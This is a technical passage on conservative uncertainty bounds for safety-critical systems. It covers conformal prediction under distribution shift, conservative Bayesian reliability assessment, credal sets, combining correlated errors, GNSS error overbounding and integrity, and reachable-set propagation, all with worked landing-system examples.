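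The bound is often pessimistic. In the earlier example, 10% of approaches were to snowy runways, where the camera's errors were four times as large, and ±2.02 m covered 90% of all approaches. If a hard winter raises the share of snowy approaches to 14%, ε is 0.04. Coverage falls to 87.7%, which is above the bound of 86% because the interval still covers many snowy approaches. Calibrating at 94% gives ±2.60 m, which covers 92% of approaches that winter.

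If the share of snow doubles to 20%, ε is 0.10 and the method returns no finite interval, although ±2.02 m would still cover 84%. An engineer who knows that only the share of snow has changed can instead give the snowy calibration flights more weight, which yields ±2.82 m for 90% coverage. But reweighting needs the ratio of new to old probabilities for each kind of input, which can be hard to estimate from images.

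*C-GRPO* (2026) compares the total variation bound with measured coverage for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated on school mathematics problems with a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. But the paper estimated the distance from a few features, such as how often the model solved a problem and how much its answers varied in length. Two sets of questions can match on these features and differ in others, so the estimated distance can't exceed the full distance and may be much smaller. Using it as ε could set the calibration level too low.

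### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

Total variation treats an error that moves by a centimetre the same as one that moves by a kilometre. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, distinguish small moves from large ones. Their set contains every distribution that can arise from the calibration distribution by moving each case up to a fixed distance, then letting a share ε of the cases change into anything.

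The conformal method needs only the effect on the scores. If the first step can raise each score by at most d, the worst-case threshold is

(quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + ε) + d.

An adversary who wants as many misses as possible would first raise every score by d, then move a share ε of the scores from just inside the threshold to outside it. The worst-case coverage of a threshold w is therefore F(w − d) − ε, where F(s) is the share of calibration scores at or below s. When d = 0, this is the total variation result.

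For the landing camera, suppose α = 0.10, ε = 0.04 and new lighting can change any error by up to 0.5 m. The interval's half-width is then 1.88 + 0.5 = 2.38 m. If the lighting actually changes errors by up to 1 m, coverage could be as low as 79%. If nothing changes after calibration, the interval covers 98.3% of approaches and is 45% wider than necessary.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (ImageNet), with a nominal level of 90%. They added random noise of up to u to every pixel and replaced a share p of the labels with wrong ones. The tests ranged from p = 1% and u = 0.25 to p = 5% and u = 1.0. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the robust sets stayed valid.

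They had made the changes themselves, so the radius was easy to choose here, and they set ε equal to p. The theory also requires d to be at least k·u, where k is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the image changes. Estimates of this rate gave a rather loose bound, so they used k = 2 instead, which was enough in every test. They did measure this coverage, but the proof doesn't guarantee it when k is chosen this way.

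A harder test used iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, with 182 possible labels. The calibration photographs came from the same camera sites as the training data and the test photographs from other sites. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 90%. Aolaritei and colleagues tried a grid of values for ε and d, and the smallest sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 labels. Smaller values left coverage below 90%, and larger ones added labels without need. But finding the right values took true labels from the new sites, which an engineer doesn't have before deployment. Aolaritei and colleagues leave a way of estimating the two values to future work. (Once true outcomes arrive during operation, a system can also adjust its widths as it goes.)

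The choice between raising the quantile's level and adding a distance to its value also affects how wide the interval becomes. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that conformal prediction corrects for limited data by raising the level, while the Wasserstein approach adds a distance. Raising the level widens the interval a little where calibration scores are dense and a lot where they are sparse. Suppose α is 0.02 and ε is 0.015, so the level rises from 98% to 99.5%. If the camera's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, the half-width grows from 2.33 m to 2.81 m. If 1% of frames instead have a standard deviation of 10 m, it grows from 2.5 m to 6.7 m. Adding a distance of half a metre increases the half-width by that amount in both cases, but it protects only against small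 movements.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, give up some coverage for smaller prediction sets. They reweight the calibration data and train the model so that the shift has less effect on its scores. Across six data sets, this reduced the gap between nominal and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those from a worst-case method. A gap of that size may be tolerable at a nominal 90%, but it is too large for a landing system that is allowed to miss at most once in ten million approaches.

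### Stating only part of a prior

The same approach works when the prior is uncertain. Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have to state how likely it is to fail before they have seen any failures. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that experts struggle to give a complete prior distribution, and even one or two points on it are hard to obtain. Their method, an early form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses a single point and takes the worst case over every prior that passes through it.

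Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. What matters for the plant is the chance that it fails on the next demand, which is the expected failure rate. In the worst prior that fits the expert's statement, the favourable 99% sits at exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 1% sits at a failure rate of 1, a system that always fails. The expected failure rate is then

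0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101.

So the chance of failure on the next demand could be about a hundred times the rate that the expert is 99% sure of. Even if the expert were 99% confident that the system never fails, the bound would still be 0.01, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

In the early 1990s, the protection software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was meant to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough for the plant. Some of the reasoning after that seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ made it safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true value. By the formula above, that step requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. Later testing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

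Bishop and colleagues call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure. A formula in Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, gives the effect of such evidence. If the expert has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most y, and the system then passes n independent tests, the worst expected failure rate is the largest value, over all q, of

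[θ·y(1−y)ⁿ + (1−θ)·q(1−q)ⁿ] / [θ(1−y)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ].

Here q is the failure rate at which the worst prior places the 1% of doubt. A system with a high failure rate does more harm but would probably have failed a test, so the worst value of q falls as the number of tests passed grows. After 100 tests without failure, it is about 1%.

| Tests without failure | Worst expected failure rate |
|---|---|
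| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 |

The first hundred tests remove nearly all of the penalty, provided they represent real demands and every failure is noticed. But no number of tests can bring the bound below 0.0001, because the expert has given no reason to believe the true value is lower.

The worst prior is different in each row, so it is easy to be too optimistic by accident. An engineer might keep the prior from the first row, with 1% on a system that always fails, and update it after one successful test. The test rules out such a system, so the expected failure rate drops to 0.0001. The correct bound is 26 times as high. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that a prior that is the worst case for one quantity isn't the worst case for another, and that swapping them always gives an estimate that is too optimistic.

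A wrong prior does less harm inside a conformal method, where it makes intervals wider but doesn't reduce their coverage. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) limits the extra width by using a heavy-tailed prior. But conformal methods need calibration data, and an assessor of shutdown software has no list of past failures to use.

### Miles without a fatality

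Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In a widely cited study that used no prior knowledge, the RAND Corporation had calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as those drivers.

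Suppose instead that a company designs its car to be 100 times as safe as a human driver, and is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The worst prior assigns this 90% to a car that only just meets the goal and the other 10% to a car only just worse than a human, since this pair is the hardest to tell apart by driving. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and driving n miles without a fatality multiplies them by about exp(n(p − g)), where p is the human fatality rate per mile and g is the goal rate. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. If the company starts only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and it needs 476 million miles.

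So this conservative method can require less testing than the standard one when design and simulation provide good evidence, but it requires much more after a fatality. To show a fatality rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles after one death, the company with 90% confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian starting from a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. To show a rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the company needs 79 billion miles, 16 times RAND's figure.

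Moving to a new city or updating the software also weakens the evidence. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, and the company is 99% confident that the car will be at least as safe in the next. The company then needs another 19 million miles in the new city. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The company had a specific reason to expect a very low fatality rate in the first city, but for the second it has only the belief that the car will be at least as safe.

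Later work uses the same method but changes what the assessor reports. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for a given time in the future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a plan that uses such bounds to release a car in stages, with little exposure at first and more as safe miles accumulate. It also cites work on when road testing can't feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability.

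### Credal sets and single distributions

In classification, the set is usually a credal set, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. It gives each event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Suppose a patient either has COVID-19 or is normal, and five networks put the chance of COVID-19 at 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 60%. A single distribution might average these to 30%, while the credal set keeps the whole range from 10% to 60%.

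The average and the range can lead to different treatment. With the hospital utilities used earlier, the average chance of 30% gives no action an expected utility of 7.0 and more tests 5.2, so the hospital does nothing. Over the whole range, the worst expected utility is 4.0 for no action and 4.4 for more tests, so a hospital that guards against the worst case orders tests. The average gives each network equal weight, and there may be no good reason to do so. The range depends entirely on the two most extreme networks, so one badly trained network can widen it a lot.

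Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two representations fairly by building both from the same networks' predictions. The credal set bounded each class's probability by the lowest and highest values that any network gave. They calculated three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation and used them to reject cases that the classifier was likely to get wrong and to detect images unlike the training data.

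Neither representation was consistently better. For rejecting likely mistakes, the best measure for single distributions ranked first in the statistical tests, but its lead was tiny, with average scores of 0.9823 and 0.9822 on small photographs. For telling those photographs from pictures of house numbers, the best credal measure had an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.817 for the best measure for single distributions. The choice of measure made a bigger difference than the choice of representation. Another popular credal measure, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, scored only 0.780 on the same task.

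Both tasks depend only on how the uncertainties rank the cases, so the study can't show whether credal sets contain the true probabilities. They may not, because a credal set built from an ensemble, like the ensemble's spread, doesn't reflect errors that all the networks share.

### Choosing the set

All of these methods require someone to choose the set, and that choice can produce almost any width. In the first table, raising ε from 0.04 to 0.099 increases the half-width from 1.88 m to 3.29 m, and raising it to 0.1 makes the half-width unlimited. Long and colleagues note that the robust approach requires the set to contain the true distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and that the engineer must know a bound on the shift in advance. Calibration data alone can't supply that bound, because they come from before the shift.

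Conservative Bayesian inference has the same weakness, though it is easy to overlook. The figure of 3.88 billion miles after one fatality depends on the assumption, made because tyres and engines sometimes fail, that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. If the lower limit were 10⁻¹⁶, the figure would be 4.4 billion. Without a lower limit, no amount of driving would be enough, because the worst prior would put its 90% on a fatality rate of zero, which the fatality rules out.

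Defenders of these methods can reply that a single distribution is also a set, with one member. An engineer who ignores distribution shift has chosen ε = 0, which is almost certainly wrong, and a complete prior contains many more assumptions than one stated point. Wang and colleagues cite a similar argument, that a single distribution usually needs assumptions beyond those that separate the plausible from the implausible. When the set is declared, critics can also ask what evidence supports ε = 0.04, or calculate how large a shift the system could tolerate. An interval of ±2.58 m keeps 90% coverage for any shift up to 0.09, and an airline can compare that with how much its weather has varied between past winters.

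Every method does need such a judgement, but that doesn't make a particular set correct. If an engineer picks ε after seeing which widths the airline will accept, the interval is just padded to an acceptable width, even though a theorem accompanies it. The engineer should choose the set first, based on facts about the world. For example, weather records might show that snow never accounts for more than 20% of approaches. That would support ±2.82 m, whereas a total variation set large enough to include the same winters supports no interval at all.

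Specific reasons for choosing a set of distributions matter most when misses must be very rare. If a system may miss only once in ten million approaches, a total variation set gives it a finite interval only if ε is below one in ten million. Comparing a few thousand flights can't establish that ε is that small, so the system's designers have to argue from physics about how far haze, glare or a crooked mount can move an error.

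## Adding up errors from several sources

A landing system's position error has several causes. Haze blurs the runway's corners, the camera sits slightly crooked in its mount, the lens drifts from its calibration, and the runway map contains surveying errors. Engineers usually study these causes one at a time and get an interval for each, but the aircraft needs an interval for the total error.

Adding the four 95% intervals can produce an interval that covers the total error less than 95% of the time. Suppose each error is zero in 95% of approaches and 10 m in the other 5%. An interval of ±1 m then covers each error 95% of the time, and the four intervals add up to ±4 m. If the large errors occur independently, at least one occurs in 18.5% of approaches, so the combined interval covers the total error in only 81.5% of them. If no two large errors occur on the same approach, the figure is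 80%.

In other cases, adding the intervals makes the result far too wide. If the four errors are independent and Gaussian with σ = 1 m, each has a 95% interval of ±1.96 m. Adding these intervals gives ±7.84 m, which covers the total error 99.99% of the time.

### Three ways to add four errors

The right width for the total depends on what the engineer is willing to assume about how the errors are related. For four errors with σ = 1 m and a nominal level of 95%:

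| Assumption | Half-width for the total (m) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian and independent | 3.92 |
| Gaussian and fully correlated | 7.84 |
| Nothing about how the errors are related | 9.99 |

Independent errors partly cancel. If four of them each have a standard deviation of 1 m, their variances add to 4 m², so the total has a standard deviation of 2 m. If the four errors are instead fully correlated, they always move together, and their standard deviations add to 4 m.

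The widest interval comes from the union bound, which divides the 5% allowance for misses equally among the four errors. Each gets 1.25%, which requires ±2.50 m. The total can fall outside ±9.99 m only if at least one error falls outside its own interval, and the chance of that is at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%. This argument works whatever the distribution of each error, but each interval must be valid at 98.75%. Conformal calibration then needs at least 79 examples per cause instead of 19.

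Full correlation is the worst case only if the errors are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them is also Gaussian. Four errors can each be Gaussian but linked so that a very large value of one always comes with moderately large values of the others. The total can then exceed 7.84 m more than 5% of the time. It can't exceed 9.35 m more than 5% of the time, because each error averages 2.34 m in its worst 5% of cases.

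Even a weak positive correlation makes the interval too narrow if the engineer has assumed independence. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors, the total's standard deviation is 2.53 m, and the ±3.92 m interval covers 88%.

The union bound gets wider relative to the independent calculation as the number of errors grows. For an average of ten errors, each with σ = 1 m, and a one-sided risk of one in 1,000, formulas from Liu and colleagues give 3.72 m under the union bound and 0.98 m under independence. They left conformal methods out of their experiments because of this growing gap. But the union bound still holds if all ten errors share a cause, while the 0.98 m figure assumes they are independent. The union bound is also closer to the full-correlation result when misses must be very rare. At a risk of two in ten million, the total of the four errors needs ±21.8 m under the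 union bound and ±20.8 m under full correlation.

### Combining two estimates of the same position

Ignoring correlation also makes intervals too narrow when two instruments measure the same thing. For example, two cameras might each estimate the aircraft's sideways position with a variance of 1 m². If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates halves the variance. But if both cameras use the same runway map, they share its errors. With a correlation of ρ, the average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.9 m² when ρ is 0.8. A nominal 90% interval that assumes independence then contains the true position only 78% of the time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives reused maps and decentralised sensor networks as typical cases where engineers don't know the correlation.

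Covariance intersection is a conservative rule for such cases. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two estimates, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, which give the variance in each direction and how errors in different directions are related. The engineer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

Σ⁻¹ = w·Σ₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)·Σ₂⁻¹

x = Σ·[w·Σ₁⁻¹·x₁ + (1 − w)·Σ₂⁻¹·x₂].

The weights on the two inverse matrices add up to 1 here, whereas fusion that assumes independence would give each a weight of 1 and count any shared information twice. For the two cameras, the fused variance is 1 m² for any w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same example to show that the rule does not lower the estimated variance when the correlation is unknown.

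The rule works because, if two errors have covariances A and B, the covariance of their sum is at most A/ω + B/(1 − ω) for any correlation and any ω between 0 and 1. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) describes this bound. When A and B are both 1 m² and ω is one half, the bound is 4 m², which is the variance of the sum when the errors are fully correlated. The error of the fused estimate is also a sum of two weighted errors. Applying the bound to it with ω = w gives Σ, so the true covariance can't be larger than Σ. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) adds the condition that both input covariances are themselves conservative.

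In one dimension, the best choice of w just selects the more precise estimate, so covariance intersection is more useful when each instrument is more precise in a different direction. Suppose a camera has a variance of 1 m² sideways and 9 m² in height, while a radar has the reverse. With w at one half, the fused variance is 1.8 m² in both directions, compared with 0.9 m² under independence. A designer who needs only separate intervals for the two directions would do better to take the sideways position from the camera and the height from the radar, each with a variance of 1 m². But a navigation filter needs a full covariance matrix, which that choice doesn't supply.

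*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic because it can't use information that really is independent. But if half of each camera's variance is known to come from independent sensor noise, the average has a variance of at most 0.75 m². *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes this kind of partial knowledge as a set of admissible covariances, and a smaller set allows a tighter bound.

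All of these results limit the variance, which only loosely constrains how often rare, large errors occur. An error with a variance of 1 m² exceeds 5 m about once in 1.7 million cases if it is Gaussian, but it can do so in 4% of cases if its distribution has another shape.

### Why bounding the tail is not enough

Satellite navigation needs bounds on very rare errors. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites, and its position error is a weighted sum of the errors in those distances. The weights depend on which satellites are in view. Whoever supplies the error bounds doesn't know the weights, so the bounds must remain conservative whatever the weights are.

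*Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions* (Rife, Walter and Blanch, 2004) explains that when errors are added, it isn't sufficient to check that each one's chance of falling beyond some distant limit is no larger than a Gaussian's. For example, an error might always be either +2.5 m or −2.5 m, with equal probability. A Gaussian with σ = 1 m has a 99% interval of ±2.58 m, which always contains this error. For the sum of two such errors, the Gaussian calculation gives ±3.64 m. But if the errors are independent, they have the same sign half the time and add up to +5 m or −5 m, so coverage is 50%.

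DeCleene proposed a stricter condition in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is at most x, and Fₒ(x) the same probability under the overbound. For distributions centred on zero, the condition is

Fₒ(x) ≥ F(x) for x < 0, and Fₒ(x) ≤ F(x) for x > 0.

The overbound must have at least as much probability as the actual error beyond every distance from zero, on both sides. No Gaussian centred on zero can overbound the ±2.5 m error, however wide it is, because half of the error's probability lies at −2.5 m and such a Gaussian always has less than half of its probability below that point.

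The condition carries over to sums of independent errors when the errors and their overbounds are all symmetric and unimodal, meaning that they have a single peak. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, give a proof that replaces one error at a time. Let X and Y be the errors and Yₒ the overbound of Y. Replacing Y with Yₒ changes the probability that the sum is at most z by

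∫₀^∞ [f(z + x) − f(z − x)]·[F_Y(x) − Fₒ(x)] dx,

where f is the density of X, the height of its probability curve. The overbounding condition makes the second bracket zero or positive. If z is negative, z + x is closer to zero than z − x. Since X is symmetric with one peak, its density is at least as high there, so the first bracket can't be negative either. The replacement therefore adds probability to the left tail of the sum, and by symmetry to the right tail. The engineer can then replace X in the same way. If X had two peaks, the first bracket could be negative and the argument would fail.

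Gaussian overbounds are convenient because their sum is also Gaussian. If satellite i has weight sᵢ and an overbound with standard deviation σᵢ, the variance of the position's overbound is the sum of sᵢ²σᵢ².

Overbounding can make intervals much wider when the real error has heavy tails. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 1 m in 99% of cases and 3 m in the rest. Its overall standard deviation is only 1.04 m, but a Gaussian that overbounds it down to a probability of one in ten million in each tail must have a standard deviation of about 2.46 m.

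### Errors with a bias

Reflections from buildings lengthen a signal's path, so real distance errors are often lopsided. Paired overbounding allows for this by using two Gaussians, one shifted left by b and the other shifted right by b. Their cumulative probabilities must enclose the real one everywhere:

F_L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ F_R(x) for all x.

This condition still holds when independent errors of any shape are added. For each possible value of one error, replacing the other with its left bound never lowers the probability that the sum is at most z. Averaging over those values preserves the inequality.

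But the bound adds the shifts at full size, so they don't cancel. For four errors that each have σ = 1 m and b = 0.5 m, the 95% half-width is 3.92 + 2 = 5.92 m. In satellite navigation, a shift of half a standard deviation on each of ten satellites can widen the bound by up to 30% at a risk of one in ten million per side.

The left bound must also stay above the real distribution on the right, where it needs a thinner tail than the real one, so widening it is risky. Suppose the real error is Gaussian with σ = 1 m, and the left bound is shifted 1 m to the left and has σ = 1.8 m. The probability of an error of at most 2 m is 97.7%, but the bound gives only 95.2%, so it isn't an overbound. Rife and colleagues show a similar failure. Recorded data cause a more basic problem, because their cumulative probability reaches 1 at the largest recorded error, while a Gaussian's never does. *Cauchy-Gaussian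 Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) notes that paired Gaussian bounds typically need large shifts as a result.

Rife and colleagues relax the condition by letting the bound have a total probability above 1. The left-hand condition becomes

F(x) ≤ (1 + ε)·F_L(x),

where ε is the excess mass. With ε = 0.1, the left bound in the example above becomes valid. However, each added error multiplies the total by another factor of 1 + ε, so the designer has to divide the permitted risk by (1 + ε)ⁿ for n errors. At a risk of one in ten million per side, ε = 0.1 widens the Gaussian part of the bound by about 3% for ten errors and 13% for forty. This is cheap because Gaussian tails fall so quickly that a small increase in width offsets a large factor in the risk. Rife and colleagues identify sensitivity to outliers in the recorded data as the method's main weakness.

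If an error has heavier tails than a Gaussian, no Gaussian can bound it sufficiently far out. One remedy is to bound only the core of the distribution and assume that the remaining probability lies at infinity. When n errors are added, the leftover probability for each must be less than about 1/n of the permitted risk, or the bound on the sum becomes infinite. With ten errors and a permitted risk of two in ten million, each leftover probability must be below two in 100 million. Confirming that from data with 95% confidence would take about 150 million independent readings, with none outside the core. Trilles and colleagues say that engineers rarely use this technique and often assume instead that the overbound holds to infinity.

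The independence assumption is also doubtful. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* describes independence between satellites as "virtually never true", because neighbouring signals pass through similar air and reflect off the same surroundings. It concludes that users can usually assert the conditions behind these theorems but not demonstrate them. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* points out that combining readings over time also breaks independence.

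### What extra width and a miss do in service

The receiver uses the overbounds to calculate the protection level that it compares with the alert limit (some standards call this the alarm limit). For Gaussian overbounds with shifts bᵢ,

protection level = K·√(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²) + Σ |sᵢ|·bᵢ.

The factor K depends on the permitted risk. According to Trilles and colleagues, the international aviation standard for precision approaches permits a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per 150-second approach. A failure means the position stays outside the protection level for more than 6 seconds. For a single Gaussian reading, that risk corresponds to K = 5.2, although the factors used in practice also allow for correlation over time. Requirements vary with the phase of flight. En route, the horizontal alert limit is 2 or 4 nautical miles and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

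The integrity diagram plots each position error against its protection level. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, define the possible outcomes, here applied to a landing system with an alert limit of 10 m:

| True error (m) | Protection level (m) | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | Normal | The aircraft lands, and the bound was correct |
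| 3 | 10.4 | Unavailable | The aircraft goes around |
| 9 | 7.8 | Misleading | The bound was wrong, but the error was tolerable |
| 13 | 7.8 | Hazardously misleading | The approach continues with an intolerable error and no warning |

Extra width does not affect availability until the protection level exceeds the alert limit, which rules out the whole approach. With a total σ of 1.5 m and no shifts, the protection level is 7.8 m. If an engineer pads σ to 2 m, the protection level rises to 10.4 m, which is over the limit, and all four rows become "unavailable", including the hazardous one. In satellite navigation, the loss of availability is usually partial, because the padding excludes only the times when the satellites are poorly placed.

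Understating σ has the opposite effect. If the real σ is 3 m but the system assumes 1.5 m, the error exceeds the 7.8 m protection level in about one approach in 107, and exceeds 10 m in about one in 1,170. The permitted rate is one in five million. Misleading results are about ten times as common as hazardous ones here, so an operator who records the misleading ones can find the fault sooner.

An integrity diagram can show no problem even when one satellite's error is badly bounded, if the other satellites compensate for it. Tossaint and colleagues therefore recalculate the position for every combination of four or more satellites in view. On one critical day in the Canary Islands, the usual diagram for a European test system showed no misleading results, but the recalculation showed a very large number of them. The test system was never approved for safety-critical use. For EGNOS, the operational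 European system, every error they checked over more than three months stayed within its vertical protection level.

### Bounds that depend on the situation

Classical overbounds use one distribution for all conditions, so a satellite in clear view gets the same bound as one behind a tower. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to produce a separate overbound for each situation from inputs such as the satellite's elevation and signal strength.

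For the left bound, the network estimates quantiles of the error at 100 evenly spaced probability levels τ. Each estimate has the form

q(τ) = m(τ) + σ·z(kτ/(1 + ε)),

where z(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian falls with probability p. The network learns σ, k and the values m(τ), with k restricted to between 1 and 1 + ε. The overbound is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the smallest m(τ) as its mean. This choice guarantees that (1 + ε)·F_L(q(τ)) is at least τ at every level. The right bound comes from repeating the procedure with the errors' signs reversed.

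The training loss has three terms:

loss = weighted quantile loss + λ·(looseness) + β·(disorder).

The quantile loss for level τ is the distance in metres between the real error and the estimate, multiplied by τ when the real error is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below, so the average loss is lowest at the true quantile. Liu and colleagues weight this loss by 1/(4τ(1 − τ)), so the 1% level counts about 25 times as much as the median. Looseness is the total distance between the overbound and the estimated quantiles, and disorder is a penalty for quantiles in the wrong order.

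Penalising loose bounds can pull the estimated quantiles inwards and make the bound too narrow. Liu and colleagues compensate by multiplying each quantile level τ by 1 − 200λ, which makes it slightly more extreme. In a test on synthetic data, smaller corrections left the bound too narrow for the outermost 1% of the distribution. They describe the factor as a heuristic margin, not a formal guarantee.

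The construction is guaranteed to be conservative relative to the network's own quantile estimates. It is conservative relative to the real error only if those estimates are at least as extreme as the true quantiles, which depends on how well training worked.

Extending the guarantee from the 100 levels to the values between them takes three assumptions. The real cumulative distribution must be continuous and strictly increasing. The guarantee must cover a range that stops short of probability zero, with a finite grid of levels inside it. And the quantiles of both the real error and the bound must change at limited rates, L₁ and L₂, as the probability level changes. If h is the largest spacing between levels, the bound holds throughout the range when its margin at every grid level exceeds

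(L₁ + L₂)·h.

This is difficult in the tails, where quantiles change quickly. For a Gaussian error with σ = 1 m and a bound of similar width, levels spaced 1% apart require a margin of about 0.75 m if the range stops at 1%, and about 6 m if it stops at 0.1%. Putting more levels in the tails would reduce the margin.

Liu and colleagues calculated protection levels at a risk of 10⁻³ on each side, for a single error and for the average of ten. The table gives the reduction in the distance between the left and right protection levels. The main comparison is with two-step overbounding, which first encloses the errors between symmetric, single-peaked distributions and then overbounds those with Gaussians.

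| Data and older bound | Single error | Average of ten | Same inputs for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic mixtures, two-step | 7–12% | 18–24% | Yes |
| Troposphere, two-step | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Ionosphere, existing aviation bound | 70% | 50% | Yes, but in coarse bins |
| Ionosphere, two-step | 91% | 87% | No |
| City reflections (multipath), two-step | 83% | 79% | No |

The largest reductions therefore come mainly from using information about the situation that the two-step bounds in those comparisons ignored. The ionospheric comparison with the existing aviation bound is fairer, and still shows a large gain. For the troposphere, the 6% and 10% come from a version that uses the symmetry of the errors, but the general version gave a range 19% wider than the two-step bound for the average of ten.

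The finding that the bounds stay conservative on real data is empirical. For multipath and the ionosphere, Liu and colleagues subtracted the predicted mean from each error, divided by the predicted σ, and compared the pooled results with a standard Gaussian. Pooling can hide a small share of situations in which the predicted σ is dangerously low. Suppose the predicted σ is half the real value in 1% of situations and too large in the rest. In that 1%, errors exceed a nominal 99.9% interval about 10% of the time, but the rate across all situations is still about the nominal one in 1,000.

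The figures for averages of ten also assume independent errors, which is hard to defend when the signals reflect off the same street. As a further safeguard, Liu and colleagues trained five networks and used the widest bound on each side, which they also call a heuristic. Their risk of 10⁻³ per side is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁷ used for the landing system above. At the landing system's total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, fewer than one of their three million ionospheric errors would be expected to fall outside a correct bound, so the data could not confirm that a bound was correct.

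## Planning with bounds over many steps

A landing system that plans the next twenty seconds of an approach needs a bound for each second, and the error at each step carries over into the next. The usual method replaces every value in the calculation with a set of possible values. At each step, the engineer computes a set containing every output the model could produce, then uses it as the input to the next step.

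### Carrying a set through a model

In a neural network, the sets are usually intervals, one for each input. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact output interval by searching over all permitted inputs for the model's lowest and highest outputs. These two searches need many runs of the model. Interval bound propagation, one of the faster methods the paper compares, passes the intervals through the network once, layer by layer. For example, multiplying [−1, 1] by 2 gives [−2, 2], and adding 1 gives [−1, 3]. A rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero, then gives [0, 3].

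The result always contains the true range, but it can be too wide because separate intervals ignore how the values depend on each other. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1]. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, another outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. Each unit has the interval [0, 1], so the computed interval for their sum is [0, 2]. But only one unit can be above zero at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1.

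A model of motion works the same way, with time steps in place of layers. Suppose x is an aircraft's sideways deviation from its planned path in metres. If nobody corrects it, the deviation grows by 20% a second, and gusts add up to 0.1 m in either direction:

x′ = 1.2x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If the interval for the deviation has radius r, its radius one second later is 1.2r + 0.1. Starting from a deviation of zero, the radius reaches 0.22 m after two seconds, 0.74 m after five and 2.60 m after ten. This bound is exact for the model, because a gust of 0.1 m in the same direction every second would produce a deviation of 2.60 m. The bound is still very cautious if the gusts are independent. If each is equally likely to take any value in its range, the standard deviation after ten seconds is only 0.53 m.

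These intervals are examples of reachable sets. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) defines a reachable set as all the outputs that a model can produce at a given time. The system is safe if no reachable set overlaps the unsafe region.

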